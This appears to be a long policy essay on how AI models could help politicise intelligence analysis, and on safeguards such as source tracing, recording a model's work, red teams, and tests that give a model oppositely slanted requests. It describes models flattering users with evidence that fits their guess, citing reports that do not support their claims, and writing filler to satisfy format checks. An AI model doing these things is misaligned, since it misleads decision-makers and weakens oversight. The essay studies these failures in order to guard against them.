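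Another recent experiment is closer to intelligence analysis in one respect, because the AI influences which evidence people see. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus drew attention to this Princeton study in *sycophantic AI distorts belief, manufacturing certainty where there should be doubt*. In the study, Batista and Griffiths used a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. In the original, people learn that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule and try to discover it by proposing other sets of three. Many guess that the rule is even numbers rising by two, try 8, 10, 12, and hear that this fits too. The actual rule is that the numbers rise, but people who start with that guess will learn this only by trying a set that breaks it, such as 1, 2, 3.

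A sycophantic AI keeps supplying examples that fit the user's guess, so the user becomes more certain without getting closer to the answer. One study describes sycophancy as "a bias in the selection of the data people see". The Bush administration's repeated requests for links between Iraq and al-Qaida introduced the same bias.

These results are compatible because Conlon and Schwardmann's participants already had the facts and gained from hearing arguments they had overlooked, while Batista and Griffiths's participants depended on the AI for examples. A model is therefore more likely to help an official who can see the evidence for herself than one who sees only what the model selects, as most policymakers would when consulting a model about secret intelligence.

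### Policymakers who question a model themselves

Direct access to AI tools is spreading. The Cipher Brief has claimed that the CIA's Osiris is beginning to let policymakers explore intelligence themselves. According to The Indian Express, the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy calls for giving advanced AI tools to the department's three million civilian and military personnel, "at all classification levels". These personnel include senior officials who commission assessments.

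When an official asks how soon a country could build a nuclear weapon, an analyst may first explain that the answer depends on whether the official means a crude device or a usable missile warhead, and on whether the country's leaders have decided to build one. A good analyst will also say if the best source has been wrong before, or if nobody knows. A model can do all this if someone has instructed it to and the files contain the warnings. But it may also just answer the question as asked, and the official cannot tell which caveats an experienced analyst would have added.

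A policymaker's private conversation with a chatbot lacks most of the checks on a formal assessment. No other agency comments on the answer or records a dissent. Gates relied heavily on members of Congress from both parties reading the same papers as the president, but they would not see this conversation. In 2002, Douglas Feith's staff spent months searching raw reports to build a case that bypassed the agencies, a task that a single aide with a suitable model and access to the files might finish in an afternoon.

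Letting policymakers question a model directly has one advantage for analysts' independence. Pillar attributes most politicisation to analysts knowing what policymakers would like to hear, and repeated questions are one way they find out. An official who tries out her theories on a model first does not reveal them to the analysts who write her assessments. She may also drop the weak ones, as some of Conlon and Schwardmann's participants appear to have done with their first inclinations. This works only if she later reads the analysts' paper with an open mind. If she comes to the briefing with ten pages of machine-written support for her theory, the analysts will soon learn what she wants to hear.

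### The claim that flattering models led to war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and the war went much worse than its supporters had hoped. AI Productivity's *When AI Agrees Too Readily* describes an "analysis" which argues that sycophantic models were central to drawing the United States deeper into the confrontation, because officials used them to test strategies and got their own assumptions back. The site does not name the analysis or its author, and it sets aside the details of how officials used AI in their deliberations, although the claim depends on them.

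The analysis was probably House of Saud's *Was the Iran War Caused by AI Psychosis?*, an article published about three weeks into the war on a website that covers Saudi affairs. Its opening paragraph, reproduced in Elektrine's *Was the Iran War caused by AI psychosis?*, attributes a forecast of rapid regime collapse to "AI simulations" and a forecast that American forces would secure the Strait of Hormuz in 12 hours to "AI logistics models". It does not identify the models or the people who ran them. The article connects these failed forecasts to research showing that models trained on human ratings often mirror their users' biases.

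That research is sound, and the war did not produce the predicted collapse. These facts make the theory conceivable, but they are not evidence that a model gave a decision-maker a flattering answer before the attack, let alone that the answer affected the decision. A forecast can also be too optimistic for other reasons, such as poor data about Iran's forces or a simulation that left out how Iran might respond.

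Reporters have documented narrower uses of AI. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) says senior American officials acknowledged using the Maven Smart System, a program that combines data from many sources, to identify targets and help choose weapons. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Anthropic's Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". Producing intelligence assessments is closer to the use that matters here, but the report describes Claude's use during the strikes, when the president had already decided to attack.

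Commentators blurred this distinction early. On 17 March, CleanTechnica's *AI — Used In Deciding To Attack Iran, Productivity Paradox, Suicide Instigator* (2026) said that Trump and his team had apparently used AI to decide whether to attack, then cited a report that the military had used Claude to inform the attack. Marcus's *In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations*, published two weeks later, was more careful. Marcus called his thoughts a "hot take", based them partly on a diplomat's overheard remarks and wrote that the United States had "presumably" used AI in its strategy.

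By November, former officials were criticising AI in the war for different reasons. They said in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that the systems had largely done what their operators set them to do. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, thought that leaders had mistaken the speed and scale of the strikes for progress towards victory. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense departments, thought the biggest risk was that nobody checks the machine's answer afterwards. A strike on the first day of the war hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 150 people. Media reports blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and excessive reliance on AI, though the Pentagon has not released its findings.

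Human analysts had also given the administration an unwelcome judgement in the intelligence report, which concluded that even a large-scale war was unlikely to bring down Iran's government. Officials willing to disregard that judgement did not need flattery from a model to persuade them. Records of what they asked a model, if any exist, could still show that its answers encouraged them, but nobody has published such records.

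### One system in place of several teams

A single official misled by a single model is at least surrounded by people who may disagree with her. That protection weakens if all of them use the same system. Suppose three teams answer a yes-or-no question separately, each is right 70% of the time, and one team's mistakes have no connection with another's. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

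0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 ≈ 0.78

If three copies of one system replace the teams, and the copies are also right 70% of the time and all make the same mistakes, their majority is right only 70% of the time because the second and third answers add no information.

The minister loses something else as well. The independent teams agree unanimously in only 37% of cases, but when they do, they are right 93% of the time. When they split two to one, the majority is right 70% of the time. She can therefore see which questions are difficult and be more cautious about those. The copies always agree:

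| | Three independent teams | Three copies of one system |
|---|---|---|
| Majority is right | 78% | 70% |
| All three agree | 37% of cases | 100% of cases |
| Right when all three agree | 93% | 70% |

A reader who does not know that three papers came from the same system may be 93% confident in their unanimous answer when only 70% confidence is justified.

These figures overstate the combined accuracy of the human teams, which are never fully independent. Analysts attend the same training, read the same reports and work for the same president. In 2002 several American agencies shared the assumption that Iraq was hiding weapons, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed. If the three teams shared one answer in half of all cases and worked independently in the rest, their majority would be right about 74% of the time. A single system that was right 80% of the time would be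 more accurate, and an agency might reasonably prefer it for translating documents or counting aircraft.

If offices shared one model, readers would lose the warning that disagreement provides, even if average accuracy rose. Before the Iraq war, the Department of Energy's dissent over the aluminium tubes showed readers of the estimate that the question was open. Three offices using one model might have produced three confident papers with the same mistake. Giving each office a different model would help somewhat, but models trained on similar text and searching the same files will still share many errors.

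Politicisation is easier when one system writes several assessments than when separate teams do. If three teams split two to one, an official can reverse the majority by swaying one of the two that agree. If all three agree, she has to sway two. Anyone on a team she presses may object. If one system writes all three papers, she may only need to edit one line of its standing instructions.

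## Source tracing and analytic standards

Readers can catch some slanted assessments by source tracing, or following each claim back to the report it rests on. Tracing works whether a person or a language model wrote the text, and it doesn't require guessing the author's motives. American agencies have rules that should make tracing possible, but they wrote most of them with human authors in mind.

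### What the directives require

After the failures over Iraq, Congress passed a reform law in 2004 that told the new Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to put someone in charge of keeping assessments objective and independent of political considerations. ODNI set common standards in 2007 and approved revisions in January 2015 and June 2023, according to *IC Analytic Standards*, a page on the agencies' shared website. Analysts know the standards as Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015).

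Directive 203 forbids analysts to shape an assessment for "advocacy of a particular audience, agenda, or policy viewpoint". It also tells them not to avoid a difficult judgement just to reduce the risk of being wrong, which rules out the vague writing that a frightened analyst might retreat into. Words for likelihood have fixed meanings:

| Term | Chance |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
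| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Confidence, unlike likelihood, describes how good the evidence and reasoning are. For example, an analyst can have high confidence that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. The directive bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, since readers easily confuse the two.

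Analysts should make clear which statements come from intelligence reports, which are assumptions and which are their own judgements. If an argument depends on an assumption, they should say so and explain what would follow if the assumption were wrong. They should assess plausible alternative explanations, acknowledge significant contrary information and say whether a judgement has changed since the last paper on the subject.

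Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires analysts to add a numbered endnote wherever a judgement depends on a source. They should cite the most original report available rather than a later summary. They must also describe anything that affects a source's credibility, such as its access, motives or possible bias. The directive strongly encourages a short statement on the sources as a whole, including which ones conflict.

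These rules have gaps that matter more once AI writes drafts. In a crisis, an agency may issue a paper first and add the sources up to 30 days later. That would have been far too late in the case of the Chinese ship that American troops nearly boarded. Agencies also remove all sourcing from public versions. Directive 206 applies only to certain types of paper that an agency has reviewed and sent out, so it does not seem to cover an answer a policymaker gets directly from a chatbot.

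### The rules on AI and their uncertain status

ODNI's Directive 505, *Artificial Intelligence*, dates from 17 January 2025, three days before Trump returned to office. It makes staff responsible for any analysis they derive from AI and requires that they be able to challenge or reject a system's findings. Agencies must tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, for example with a watermark, unless secrecy or operational needs prevent it. They must also keep data traceable between a system's inputs and outputs "to the maximum extent practicable". Most of the directive does not apply to free public AI tools that an agency has not modified.

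Parts of Directive 505 relied on President Biden's October 2024 memorandum. In June 2026, President Trump cancelled that memorandum "and associated guidance" in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The White House's accompanying *Fact Sheet* (2026) called Biden's memorandum outdated and said it burdened AI adoption. The new memorandum gave officials 90 days to write replacement rules for national security systems, after which each agency was to update its own rules. It requires AI to be reliable and forbids embedding ideological bias, but its public text does not mention analytic standards or sourcing.

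The Federation of American Scientists' list *Intelligence Community Directives* still showed Directives 203, 206 and 505 in July 2026. The first two had no connection with Biden's memorandum, so they were probably still in force in December. Directive 505's status by then is uncertain because its required impact assessments and risk rules came from the cancelled memorandum, though its rules on traceability and notice did not. An act of Congress also requires the Director of National Intelligence to keep AI policies up to date, including on documentation and audits, according to PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies*. Some version of these rules should therefore survive, though perhaps a looser one. In March 2026 the director's office was already working on a framework to speed up AI adoption, according to Defense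 One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption*.

### Tracing one judgement

Suppose a model drafts this passage about Norvia, an invented country:

*Norvia's new missile is very likely operational. Crews trained with it in February, the army has moved launchers to a forward base, and two sources report that the defence minister approved its deployment in March.*

The passage reads well, and every factual claim has a citation. An analyst opens the four reports and finds the following:

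| Claim | Report cited | What the report contains | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crews trained in February | Intercepted call, 20 January | A colonel says training "will start next month" | First-hand, but about a plan |
| Launchers are at a forward base | Satellite image | Six covered trucks, labelled "possible launchers" | Clear image, uncertain identification |
| The minister approved deployment | Agent in the defence ministry | The claim, as a colleague told it to the agent | Second-hand, from an agent with a good record |
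| The minister approved deployment | Allied intelligence service | The same claim | The same colleague |

The first citation does not support the claim, because the model presented a plan as something that had happened. A hurried checker could miss this, since the report exists and covers the right crews and month. In the second claim, the model dropped the word "possible".

The claim about the minister matches both reports, but they have a single origin. This is how a story can appear well supported when it isn't, as with the hundred or so reports that all came from Curveball. Suppose the analyst starts at 50%, and a report like this is three times as likely to appear if the minister approved deployment as if he did not. The odds after one report, and after two independent ones, are

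one report: 1 × 3 = 3 to 1, or 75%

two independent reports: 1 × 3 × 3 = 9 to 1, or 90%

On the official scale, the first figure is "likely" and the second is "very likely". The allied report makes it somewhat more certain that the colleague told this story, but it is almost no evidence that the story is true. An analyst often cannot tell from the reports alone that they share an origin, because agencies and their allies hide their informants' identities. She may have to ask the collectors to compare names for her.

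The main judgement has no citation of its own, which is reasonable for a conclusion. But it depends on an unstated assumption that Norvia would not deploy a missile before it worked. Governments sometimes do that, to meet a deadline or to frighten a neighbour. A corrected draft might read:

*Norvia's defence minister has likely approved deployment of the new missile, according to one second-hand source. The army planned to train crews in February, and trucks that may be launchers have reached a forward base. We assume that Norvia would deploy only a working missile. If that is wrong, the missile may not be operational.*

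This version is less impressive, and an official who wanted to warn the public about Norvia would probably prefer the first. The errors in the first version all made the threat look more certain, but none of them proves that anyone wanted a particular answer. Source tracing lets the analyst correct the errors without determining why they occurred.

### What a record of the machine's work must add

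Citations show which reports a reader can check, but not how the model reached its conclusion. The model might have drawn a claim from its training and then cited a report that happened to agree. The assessment therefore also needs a record of how the model produced it.

| What to record | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Exact version and settings of the model | Whether another version would have answered differently |
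| The user's request and all standing instructions | A one-sided question, or wording that gave away the answer wanted |
| Collections searched and search terms used | Relevant files that the system never looked at |
| Passages the search returned but the draft did not use | Contrary evidence that the draft left out |
| Number of runs, with the conclusion of each | Whether someone chose a convenient answer from several |

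American rules already cover some of this for open sources. In December 2024 the director's office issued Standard 206-01, which sets rules for citing public and commercial information. Federal News Network reported that the standard also covers material from generative AI. Pangea Research, which publishes guides for open-source investigators, explains that the standard treats an AI tool much like any other source. Analysts must give enough detail for a reader to judge what the tool contributed and how far to trust it, so a note saying only "AI assisted" would not be enough.

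That standard does not cover a model working on secret reports, and the main directives are much vaguer about such use. Directives 203 and 206 date from 2015 and have no rules about prompts or repeated runs. Directive 505 requires traceability in general terms, which an agency could interpret as requiring only links to the cited reports.

How long an agency keeps the record also matters. Directive 206 requires agencies to preserve sources that might otherwise disappear, such as the transcript of a chat session. That example presumably refers to chats between people, but a conversation with a model fits the description. For most papers, agencies must keep the material for at least one year. For National Intelligence Estimates, they must keep it for as long as the judgements are meant to remain valid, up to five years. The Pentagon's inspector general published the findings on Central Command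 in early 2017, some 20 months after the first complaint, so records kept for only one year could have disappeared before the investigators finished.

### How often citations hold up

Researchers usually evaluate a model's citations by measuring the share of statements that the cited sources fully support and the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues at Stanford tested four AI search engines and found that about 52% of statements were fully supported and about 75% of citations supported their statement. At that rate, about five of the citations in an assessment with 20 would not support their statements.

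Later tests still found serious problems. A 2025 study in *Nature Communications* found that when GPT-4o with web search answered medical questions, about 30% of its statements were not supported by the sources it cited. In a test published by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union in October 2025, journalists judged about 3,000 answers from four AI assistants to questions about the news and found serious sourcing problems in 31%. The models in these studies are now old, and newer ones may well do better. Searching the open web also differs from searching an agency's own files, where reports have a standard format but often contradict each other because someone is lying.

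There is little evidence from intelligence work itself. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem et al., 2026) reviewed 74 studies of AI in open-source intelligence and related fields. More than 20 named invented facts as a concern, but only one had measured how often a complete open-source intelligence system produced them. It reported a rate of 4% under favourable conditions that others could not reproduce. Researchers had focused much more on collecting and analysing material than on verifying and reporting it.

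Even 4% is less comforting than it sounds. If it applied to each claim separately, a five-page paper with 40 claims would have a good chance of containing at least one invention:

1 − 0.96⁴⁰ ≈ 0.80

How well models perform also depends heavily on the test. Palmieri and colleagues cite a multiple-choice test of cybersecurity knowledge in which GPT-4o scored 91% and human experts averaged 72%. But in another test, models had to sort raw material, investigate it and write a report, as working analysts do, and none produced work that analysts would accept on the harder tasks. Palmieri and colleagues conclude that models can help collect and sort material for now, but that analysts should stay responsible for verification and reporting. Their review covers published research, so a secret system could be better than anything in it.

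### What British decision-makers wanted to know

*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) examines how to explain AI-derived intelligence to the people who act on it. Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation, which supports the Joint Intelligence Committee, and the interception agency GCHQ commissioned the study, which was done at the Alan Turing Institute's security centre. Over seven months, the researchers interviewed officials and ran discussion groups, then put senior officials through a simulated crisis in which some of the intelligence came from AI.

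Decision-makers were more willing to believe AI when it identified an event than when it explained a cause. They also trusted it more when intelligence from other methods agreed. Both instincts are sound, but the Norvia example shows that such agreement can mislead. An agent's report does not corroborate the model's conclusion if the model relied on the same informant.

Technical knowledge varied greatly among the officials. Hughes and colleagues recommended standard wording for describing the limits of AI, guidance on when to disclose its use in an assessment, and training for both analysts and decision-makers. They argued that the main text should remain readable for non-specialists, with technical detail available on request. They also proposed short, optional briefings before major decisions and a formal scheme for accrediting AI systems.

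These proposals would help a reader who wants to know how far to trust an assessment. They would do less to prevent politicisation, because an official who likes the conclusion has little reason to ask for the technical detail or attend an optional briefing. The main text should therefore include any warning that could change the decision, such as a warning that repeated runs of the model reached different conclusions.

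Hughes and colleagues thought that refusing to use AI could itself breach British standards, which require assessments to cover the relevant material comprehensively. In a joint foreword, the chair of the Joint Intelligence Committee and the director of GCHQ welcomed the study but did not commit to its recommendations. It is unclear how many the government has since adopted.

### Accurate sources and missing evidence

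The corrected Norvia passage would pass any citation check. But suppose the model's search had returned 12 passages, seven suggesting that the missile was operational and five suggesting that it wasn't. In one of the five, an engineer reported that the last two test flights had failed. The draft used four passages, all from the first group. Every sentence in the corrected version would be accurate, but a minister who read it wouldn't learn that the missile might not work.

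Directive 203 requires analysts to consider contrary information, but a reader can't tell whether they did, and the sourcing rules don't help much. Directive 206 does not allow analysts to add references only to show how widely they searched. The rule is sensible because busy officials don't want long lists of endnotes, but it means the finished paper doesn't list the evidence that its author or the model passed over.

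The list of unused passages would expose the failed test flights at once. It could also reveal a pattern across many papers. If the model had picked its four passages at random from the 12, the chance that all four would favour the missile is

(7 ÷ 12) × (6 ÷ 11) × (5 ÷ 10) × (4 ÷ 9) ≈ 0.07

One such paper proves little, but if passages were chosen at random, three in a row with the same proportions would occur only about once in 2,800 times. Models do not choose at random, however, and the contrary reports may have come from worse sources. An investigator would need to look for explanations like this, and the people who sort passages into "for" and "against" should not know which ones the draft used.

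A passage that the search never returned won't be on that list. If the user had typed "evidence of missile deployment", the engineer's report about test flights might have ranked too low to appear. A reviewer who saw the record of search terms could notice the one-sided wording and search again for evidence of failure. Files that the system had no permission to open are even harder to find, because the reviewer needs a list of the excluded collections and clearance to search them.

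These records are too long for a minister to read and too sensitive to circulate widely. The assessment could include a sentence or two on the most important evidence against its conclusion, and reviewers outside the office that wrote it could see the full record.

### Letting a model certify its own work

The CIA plans to use AI to compare drafts with its analytic standards. Software is well suited to some of this work, such as checking that a cited report exists, that a quotation matches the original and that no sentence containing "likely" also states a confidence level. A person can quickly confirm any of these results.

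Judging whether a report supports a claim requires interpretation, and a model that misread the colonel's "will start" while drafting may misread it again while checking. The user's wishes can also affect the check. A request that invited confirmation led one of the coding agents tested in June 2026 to miss more of the results it should have rejected. An analyst on a deadline who asks a model to confirm that her draft meets the standards is making a similar request.

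Analytic standards also reward papers for having the right form. A model can satisfy the rule on alternatives by adding a paragraph that raises and dismisses an explanation nobody believes. If an agency trained its drafting model on papers that had passed the automatic check, the model could become very good at writing such paragraphs without getting any better at weighing evidence.

The rule on political independence is the hardest for a model to certify from a finished draft, because it concerns why the author reached a conclusion. Two identical papers could differ on this point if one answered a neutral question and the other was the tenth attempt to get a "yes", but a model that sees only the text would have to give both the same mark. A certificate of compliance might then mislead the minister into thinking someone had checked for political pressure when nobody had looked at the request.

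## Independent challenge by people and by tests of the model

An analyst who checks sources can find that a claim about Norvia's missile has no support, but she may not notice that the same reports would support a different conclusion. Someone has to argue for that conclusion, and intelligence services have long assigned people to do so, with mixed results. An agency that uses language models can also test a model in ways it could not test its staff.

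### Advocates, rival teams and the Red Cell

A devil's advocate argues against a judgement whether or not he believes his objections. Marchio (2023), in *Analytical Tradecraft*, traces the name to an office that Pope Sixtus V created in the late sixteenth century, whose holder argued against proposed saints. After the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973 surprised American intelligence, William Colby, the head of the CIA, proposed a similar role for the American agencies. According to Marchio, nobody decided to create the role, but the attempt influenced later ones, including the CIA's Red Cell.

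The CIA created the Red Cell after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its members write short papers about possibilities that other analysts neglect, and label the papers as attempts to provoke thought. In a leaked 2010 paper, they asked what would happen if other countries came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism. Such a paper can widen an official's thinking, but it seldom disputes a particular assessment, so the official can still rely on a slanted one.

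A competing team works from the same evidence as the original analysts and writes its own assessment. In 2011 a few analysts who had not worked on the search for Osama bin Laden reviewed the evidence that he was living in a house in Pakistan. They gave lower odds that he was there than the CIA's lead analysts did, and President Obama heard both views before he ordered the raid. Bin Laden was there, so the reviewers' estimate was less accurate, but they had shown the president how uncertain the evidence was.

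### The Israeli review unit before October 2023

Israel has one of the oldest permanent challenge units. Military intelligence set it up in 1974, after failing to foresee the 1973 war, to check and contradict the assessments of its other branches. The unit's formal name, according to Al Majalla, is the Department of Control. Its nickname, Ipcha Mistabra, is Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is true."

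In September 2023, weeks before Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October, most Israeli officials believed that the group, which ruled Gaza, was deterred and wanted quiet. The head of the Israeli military's devil's advocate unit disagreed. According to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, he circulated written warnings on 21 and 26 September that Hamas would soon start a confrontation. He thought Hamas wanted to disrupt the recovery of its Palestinian rivals and Israel's improving relations with Saudi Arabia. He also gave this warning at two meetings, one of them attended by the head of military intelligence.

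This account comes from a letter the officer wrote two months after the attack, when he had good reason to stress his foresight. If it is accurate, the unit did its job and its warnings reached the right readers, who did not act on them. One reason may be that he warned of a confrontation without saying when, where or how it would begin. A sergeant in Unit 8200, the interception service, had found much of the missing detail and had warned since July that Hamas was rehearsing a plan to invade southern Israel. CTC Sentinel (2024) cites a former head of military intelligence who believed her warnings never reached the top. The public accounts do not show whether the review unit knew of them.

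Bar (2024) writes in *7 October* that the unit had also lost standing by then, with fewer officers, a lower-ranking commander and little relevance. More generally, according to CTC Sentinel, a devil's advocate will be wrong most of the time, so his role easily becomes a ritual. If the prevailing view is right in 19 cases out of 20 and he contradicts it every time, his readers learn nothing from another objection. His objections are informative only if he objects more often when the prevailing view is wrong, so he must be free to stay silent.

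A correct warning can look like a false alarm. Some reports suggest that Hamas first planned to attack at Passover in 2023, but called it off after noticing that Israeli forces had changed positions. The Israeli army then concluded that the warning had been mistaken.

The belief that Hamas was deterred also suited Israeli governments, which had let Qatari money into Gaza partly to keep the peace. Politicisation is therefore possible, but the published evidence fits an honest misjudgement at least as well. In either case, the challengers could present an argument to officials but could not make them take it seriously.

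### Assigned and sincere dissent

Readers may discount an objection because they know objecting is someone's job. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested this by comparing people who faced a devil's advocate with people who faced someone who really disagreed. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), she recalls that people who heard the real dissenter weighed both sides more evenly, while those who heard the devil's advocate seemed to convince themselves they had been right all along.

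The devil's advocate might have failed only because nobody knew what he really thought. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) tested this in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* by varying what participants knew about the advocate. Some knew that he believed the position he was arguing, some knew that he did not, and others did not know either way. The researchers counted the solutions participants produced and judged their quality. The real dissenter had a better effect than any of the three advocates, including the one who believed his position, so assigning the role apparently weakened even a sincere argument.

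Real disagreement also helps people share what they know. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues gave 135 groups of three a choice between four job candidates. Each member had only part of the information, and the group could identify the best candidate only by combining it. Groups whose members all first favoured the same wrong candidate hardly ever succeeded. Groups that disagreed at the start did better, even when nobody had favoured the right candidate. Intelligence agencies often divide information in a similar way, as Israel's did in 2023, so a dissenter can help analysts combine what they know even if the dissenter is wrong.

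Assigned dissent still has some value. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared 25 groups that used either a devil's advocate or a structured debate between two opposing plans in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*. The groups with an advocate took longer but produced better assumptions. Effort may also matter. An interviewee in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* describes an investment firm whose staff spend several days writing a memo on why a planned purchase is wrong, then answer questions about it. The interviewee says this closely imitates real dissent, but the example is anecdotal.

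This suggests that an agency should look for people who already disagree and give them time to make their case. The Israeli army did not do this with the sergeant. Fabian's *Lt. Col. Aryeh Amidror named as Gaza Division intel officer* reports that Amidror, the intelligence officer of the division responsible for Gaza, dismissed her warnings as "completely imaginary". In March 2026 he petitioned a court against his dismissal, arguing that he had arranged a discussion to challenge the prevailing view of Hamas. According to Israel National News' *Gaza intelligence officer's explosive defense revealed*, he did not invite her to it.

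### Trials of structured methods

Structured methods can also challenge a judgement, by making analysts set out the alternatives before they choose one. The best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer designed. The analyst draws a table with a column for each explanation and a row for each piece of evidence. She marks how well each piece fits each explanation, from −2 to 2, then adds up only the negative marks and chooses the explanation with the least evidence against it.

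Ignoring the positive marks can give odd results. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) gives an example with five pieces of evidence. Four strongly support explanation A and one strongly contradicts it, so A scores −2. One piece weakly supports explanation B, another mildly contradicts it, and the other three are unrelated to it. B scores −1 and so ranks above A.

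Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, report a randomised trial of the method with 50 British intelligence analysts. Twenty-five had half a day's training in it, and 25 had none. All 50 then judged which of four invented tribes a prisoner belonged to, using the size of each tribe and 12 clues such as his language. The right answer was the Conda, the tribe he had a 46% chance of belonging to. Nine of the 25 trained analysts chose it, compared with eight of the 24 untrained analysts whose answers the researchers could score. Only three of the trained analysts took the tribes' sizes into account, compared with 13 of the untrained analysts.

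Only five of the trained analysts applied the method strictly, relying on contrary evidence alone, so the trial is better evidence about the training than about the method at its best. It was also small, and most participants had little experience. But analysts in agencies use the method after similar training, and its supporters have little better evidence that it works.

A simple statistical correction worked much better. Mandel and colleagues made each analyst's percentages consistent, so that the four tribes added up to 100%, and then averaged the analysts' answers. This cut the average error by 61%. Averaging also dilutes a slant that affects only one or two analysts, but if they have all heard what the minister wants, the average will keep the slant they share.

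The method is supposed to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for a view one already holds. Later work casts doubt on whether analysts have this bias and whether the method reduces it. In *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024) found that Heuer's layout did not reduce the bias among 161 staff and students at a British university, although swapping the rows and columns did. Most of the 62 Dutch military analysts they tested did not show the bias. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* warns agencies against assuming that an imperfect method must be better than none.

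None of these trials included a commissioner who wanted a particular answer, so they did not test whether the method would help against politicisation. However, a reviewer could use the completed table to see if the author never considered an unwelcome explanation.

### What makes a challenge independent

The research favours sincere dissenters, but Team B shows the danger of choosing them all from one side. Richard Pipes and his colleagues sincerely held the view the organisers had picked them for, and their report gave critics of détente an official-looking paper to cite. Sincere challengers are more persuasive, so they can also make a red team more useful to someone who wants to promote a policy.

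The team's independence therefore depends first on who appoints it. Neither the commissioner nor the managers whose paper the team will attack should choose its members. Agencies could use a method from commercial arbitration, in which each side names one member and those two choose a third. Under that arrangement, the critics of détente could have named Pipes, but not a whole panel that agreed with him.

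Whoever sets the question can steer even a well-chosen team. If an official asks only whether the agencies have underestimated a threat, the best the team can report in their favour is that they have not. It should also be free to find that they exaggerated the threat. The Red Cell was created to challenge official thinking, but in March 2010 it helped to promote a policy by writing a paper, later leaked, on how to maintain French and German public support for the war in Afghanistan.

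A review team that sees only the finished assessment can test its logic but cannot find what its writers left out. The team also needs the raw reports and the collectors' notes on how reliable each report is. Douglas Feith's staff had raw reports in 2002 but still misled people because they relied on some that analysts had already discounted. For a machine-generated assessment, the team also needs the requests made to the model, the model's standing instructions and the discarded drafts.

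Finally, the team's report should reach the people who read the original, at about the same time, with the authors' reply attached. If it goes only to the head of the agency, he can circulate only the challenges he likes. Feith's staff made the opposite mistake when they briefed White House aides on criticisms they had kept from the head of the CIA.

Team B met the conditions on evidence and readers but not the one on the choice of members. The Israeli unit seems to have reached its readers but lacked the standing to influence them. Meeting all four conditions would make it much harder for an official to get the challenge she wanted, though it would not guarantee that anyone listened.

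### Testing a model with opposite requests

An agency can easily ask a model the same question 90 times without any earlier answers carrying over, which is impossible with a human analyst. This gives the agency a direct test for directional framing. Allen and Peterson recommend checking whether a conclusion holds when the request is neutral, when it invites confirmation and when it invites the opposite.

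Suppose an agency wants to test its model on whether Norvia's missile is operational. The testers fix the version of the model, its settings, its standing instructions and a set of reports. They then write three requests, all asking for an assessment of whether the missile works. One adds that the minister hopes to announce that it does, another that she hopes to announce that it does not, and the neutral request adds nothing. They run each request 30 times, starting a new conversation every time, and remove anything from the answers that would reveal which request produced them. Graders who do not know the requests then record each conclusion. The invented results are:

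| Request | "Yes" in 30 runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Minister hopes the missile works | 27 | 90% |
| Neutral | 12 | 40% |
| Minister hopes it does not work | 9 | 30% |

The gap between the two slanted requests is 60 percentage points. Some of it could be luck, since the model's answers vary from run to run. The standard error measures how much the gap would typically vary if the agency repeated the whole test:

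standard error = √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 30 + 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 30) = √0.01 = 0.10

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the result, here from about 40 to 80 points. Intervals calculated this way contain the true gap in about 95 tests out of 100. Even if the true gap were only 40 points, the minister's hopes would be changing the conclusion in a large share of runs.

Compared with the neutral request, hoping for a "yes" raised the share of "yes" answers by 50 points, with an interval of about 29 to 71. Hoping for a "no" lowered it by only 10 points, and the interval of about −14 to 34 includes zero, so that shift could be chance. On this question, the agency should worry mainly about officials who want the missile to work.

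Thirty runs of each request are enough to find a large gap but not to rule out a moderate one. When the answers are evenly split, the margin of error on the gap is about 25 points. It falls to 14 points with 100 runs of each request and 7 with 400. Halving the margin takes four times as many runs. An agency that finds no significant gap after 30 runs should not conclude that the model is immune.

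It should also test many questions, since a model may hold firm on one and give way on another. With 20 questions, though, even a perfectly steady model will probably show at least one gap that looks significant by chance:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The testers should rerun any question that shows a gap before they blame the model.

### What the test can miss

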